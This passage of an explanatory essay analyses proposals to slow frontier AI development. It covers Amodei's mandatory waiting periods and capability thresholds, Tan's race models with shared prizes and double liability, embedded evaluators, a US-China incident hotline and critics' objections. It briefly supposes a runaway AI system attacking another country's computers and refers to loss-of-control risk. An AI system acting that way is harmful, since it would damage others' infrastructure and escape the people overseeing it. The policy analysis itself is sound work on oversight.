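Amodei's outline would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. According to Diario TI, safety work could continue during the wait, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short trial of the same idea.

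Waiting loses more progress when the new model is a bigger improvement. In the earlier example, where a new model raises AI's speed-up of research from 1.8 to 2 times, a 90-day wait loses about 9 days of progress. If the new model raises it to 3 times, the same wait loses 36 days. The rule therefore loses little progress when models improve gradually and much more after a sudden leap, when people most need time to object.

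A fixed waiting period only delays a dangerous step unless someone also has the power to block it. In Amodei's outline, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. An agency would also set capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only if its safety measures had improved to match. His example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. He doesn't propose numbers for the thresholds.

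An extendable wait presumably ends unless the agency acts, so an overworked agency would let models through by default. If the law required approval instead, the same agency would delay safe models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them. Suppose five developers each finish four frontier models a year, and a team needs 30 days to test each one. Testing them all would take 600 days, so one team would keep falling behind, while two could just about keep up.

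Everyone else could object only through the agency, and only if they knew that a wait had begun. If the wait were announced publicly, they would know, but rivals would also learn that a more powerful system was coming. Tan's laggard might respond by rushing out an unsafe system.

The law would cover only frontier companies, and its effect would depend heavily on how it defined "much more capable". If it applied to any model that scored at least five points more than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a developer could train three models in a row that each gained four points and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

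A secret project is harder to deal with. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, which would reveal projects earlier than a rule that applied only at release. But a company willing to break the rule on waiting might also skip the assessment. If hiding a model brought in $2 billion and the company had a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. With an 80 percent chance, the fine would have to exceed only $2.5 billion. No fine would help if the hidden model had already caused an irreversible disaster. A law for companies also wouldn't cover a government's secret project, and an American law wouldn't bind a foreign one.

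### Sharing the prize

A competitor has less reason to hurry if the loser also gets something. In Tan's model of two players who could each deploy AGI, the player who deploys first normally takes everything. Tan works out how large a share the other player, the follower, would need for the rush to stop:

Follower's share = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

As before, *p* is the chance that the AGI is safe, *D* is what each player loses if it isn't, and *I* is the cost of deploying it. With *p* = 0.5, *D* = 10 and *I* = 1, the follower needs 5/11 of the prize (about 45 percent). The table shows what happens as the follower's share rises to that level.

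| Follower's share | Value of the AGI above which leading beats following | Value above which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

Between the two values in each row, a player would deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second. A 20 percent share makes this range slightly wider, because the leader keeps less of the prize and so finds it harder to break even. At a share of 5/11, the range disappears. The two players together also break even at a value of 22, so neither has a reason to deploy before doing so is worthwhile for both.

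The follower's share must be larger if the catastrophe would be worse. With *D* at 100, it is 49.5 percent. Since nobody knows the true values of *D* and *p*, Tan suggests setting the share somewhat too high. But with an equal split, each player would rather let the other pay for deployment, and both might wait even when the AGI was well worth deploying. Tan accepts this because the harm from delay is limited and the harm from a catastrophe may not be.

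A smaller share can be enough if rivals can still restrain each other. In the RAND example where the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20 and racing has a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 20 before that cost. If the winner had to give the loser slightly more than 20, the gap between them would fall below 40 and the gain from accelerating alone would fall below the shared cost of 10, so mutual restraint would be stable.

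Tan proposes a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. A government could enforce one against a company by taxing it. It is much harder to see who would enforce one against a country with a decisive strategic advantage, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. A share of the profits also wouldn't compensate a government that mainly feared losing its independence.

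### Making unsafe deployment expensive

In Tan's model, the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between leading and following because a player suffers it either way. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys would affect that choice. If the leader must pay an extra amount *L* when its AGI proves unsafe, and the winner takes everything, leading beats following only when the AGI's value is above:

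(*I* + (1 − *p*)*L*) / *p*

With the same numbers as before, this is 2 + *L*. A liability of 20, or twice *D*, raises it from 2 to 22, which delays the rush until the two players together break even on deployment. Tan calls this the double liability rule, and the factor of two reflects the harm to both players. A player at that point would still expect to lose 5 whether it led or followed, so liability doesn't make the race profitable.

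Ordinary liability is no use after a global disaster, since there may be no courts, no company to pay and nobody left to compensate. Even after a disaster that most people survived, a company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay for $10 trillion of damage. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over money in advance, through an independent account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose the money if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

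This is stricter than the formula, under which the developer pays only if the AGI is unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 10 that a developer is certain to lose if it deploys without a certificate has the same effect as a liability of 20.

Tan admits that no company or country could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks deposits would be most useful against severe but survivable disasters, and that even a small deposit would help. But a developer that expected to dominate the world might consider that worth losing its deposit, so he would combine deposits with a shared prize. Someone would also have to be able to judge whether an AGI was safe enough to certify.

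Amodei wants to keep the existing law under which companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei thinks that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from liability for such harm, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

### Letting outsiders see inside

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with roughly the access that employees have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. By November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He wants the law to require them at every frontier company, in a system similar to bank supervision.

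The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows why access alone isn't enough. Supervisors noticed the bank's weaknesses years earlier but acted too slowly. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous training run needs to be able to report it to someone who can stop it. If a company won't let evaluators publish the details, as happened with much of METR's evidence about Anthropic, the evaluators could still share those details confidentially with a regulator. That would keep the company's secrets from rivals, though the public would have to trust the regulator.

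Countries have a harder problem because they won't simply let each other's inspectors into their laboratories. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing technology that would let parties who distrust each other check that an agreement is being kept. Tan mentions monitoring chips directly, along with independent safety audits.

Inspections needn't be perfect to deter cheating. In the RAND example, each country gets 60 if both hold back, 70 if it secretly accelerates alone and 50 if both accelerate. Suppose a country caught accelerating early enough ends up with 50, because its rival accelerates too. Cheating is then worse on average than holding back if the chance of getting caught in time is above 50 percent. Inspectors who caught 80 percent of cheats, but half of those too late, would not be enough of a deterrent, because they would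 catch only 40 percent in time.

Good monitoring could also alarm a laggard near the end of a race, so Tan recommends combining it with a shared prize, which would give the laggard less reason to panic.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional promises, such as Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if its rivals did, are hard to put into effect because enough developers must agree. If each of five developers has an independent 80 percent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 33 percent. If four signatures are enough, the chance that the agreement takes effect rises to 74 percent, but one developer may remain free to race ahead.

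In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold they proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concerns whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The post also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

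This commitment doesn't formally depend on anyone else signing, and it lets OpenAI decide what would count as surrendering control. A conditional promise that others could rely on would name who must sign, what work each signatory must stop, and an outsider to check that they had stopped.

Agreeing with a general idea is easier than signing such a promise. Scientific American quoted a sceptic of Anthropic's proposal in June who said that Elon Musk "would never slow down". In September, Musk responded to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk didn't name any policy he supported.

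Competition law also limits what companies can promise each other. American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products could look like one. Sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. Congress could exempt some safety agreements, or require each company to wait, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

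China and the United States have taken only a small step so far. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported at the time that the two countries had also agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. In his late-November essay, Amodei credited the White House with the hotline and with encouraging further cooperation, but not with any agreement to slow down.

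A hotline could prevent a disaster. If a runaway American system attacked Chinese computers, American officials could explain that they hadn't ordered the attack and share what they knew about stopping it. But a hotline gives the other country time to object only if the call comes before the damage is irreversible. The country with the faulty system also has to notice the problem and be willing to admit it.

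### Falling behind China

David Sacks objects that a regulator would handicap the United States because China wouldn't adopt the same rules. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares the regulator to the DMV, the American agency that issues driving licences and is notorious for queues.

If American developers lost 36 days on each of five major new models, they would lose 180 days in total. If Chinese developers lost no time, that would erase almost all of the estimated six-and-a-half-month American lead. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. The loss would also be much smaller if each new model were only slightly better than the last.

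Amodei proposes restricting China through controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, while American companies take more care. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Fist and colleagues would use a longer lead to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. However, these measures might make China less willing to negotiate.

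### Who benefits and who decides

Strict rules could also protect the companies that already lead. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei's proposal exempts smaller companies, but only until they reach the frontier. The government could reduce their burden after that by paying for the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might also be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

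Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws. Common Dreams quotes him suggesting a test in which somebody writes the bill the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has said he intends to make advocating for such a law one of his top priorities.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei had partly answered this complaint in June. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wanted the government's power to block a model to cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted safeguards against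 political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Those limits would make it harder to block a company for criticising the president, but officials would still have a lot of room to interpret "loss of control". The law could require a regulator to publish its reasons, justify each extension in court and let the block lapse if the court was not persuaded. This would protect developers from a bad regulator, but it would also give wealthy developers more chances to overturn justified blocks.

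Officials might also not know enough. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026) opposed safety standards for automated AI research at that time, largely because its author doubted that policymakers could design good ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar doubts. They argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

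### Whether slowing down is enough

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and argues for braking rather than just easing off the accelerator.

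Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. He says that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Suppose each new model takes a month to build and multiplies research productivity by 1.5. Without a wait, twelve generations in a year would multiply productivity by about 130. With a 90-day wait after each model, there would be only three generations, but they would still multiply it by about 3.4, not counting any models that developers built with older AI in the meantime.

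Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks people can build it safely. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

A national ban would give American companies much less reason to race each other, but it wouldn't stop other countries. To cover them, it would need international inspections, as a waiting period would. A ban might be easier to check if inspectors only had to find very large training runs, but the bill bans AI based on its abilities, and developers may not know a system's abilities until they have built it. The temporary pause avoids part of this problem by stopping advanced development before anyone reaches superintelligence.

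The choice between slowing down and stopping depends largely on what people could do with the extra time. If a year of research would show which systems are safe, a slower pace might be enough. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can tell, the agency could know little more after a 90-day wait than it did before.
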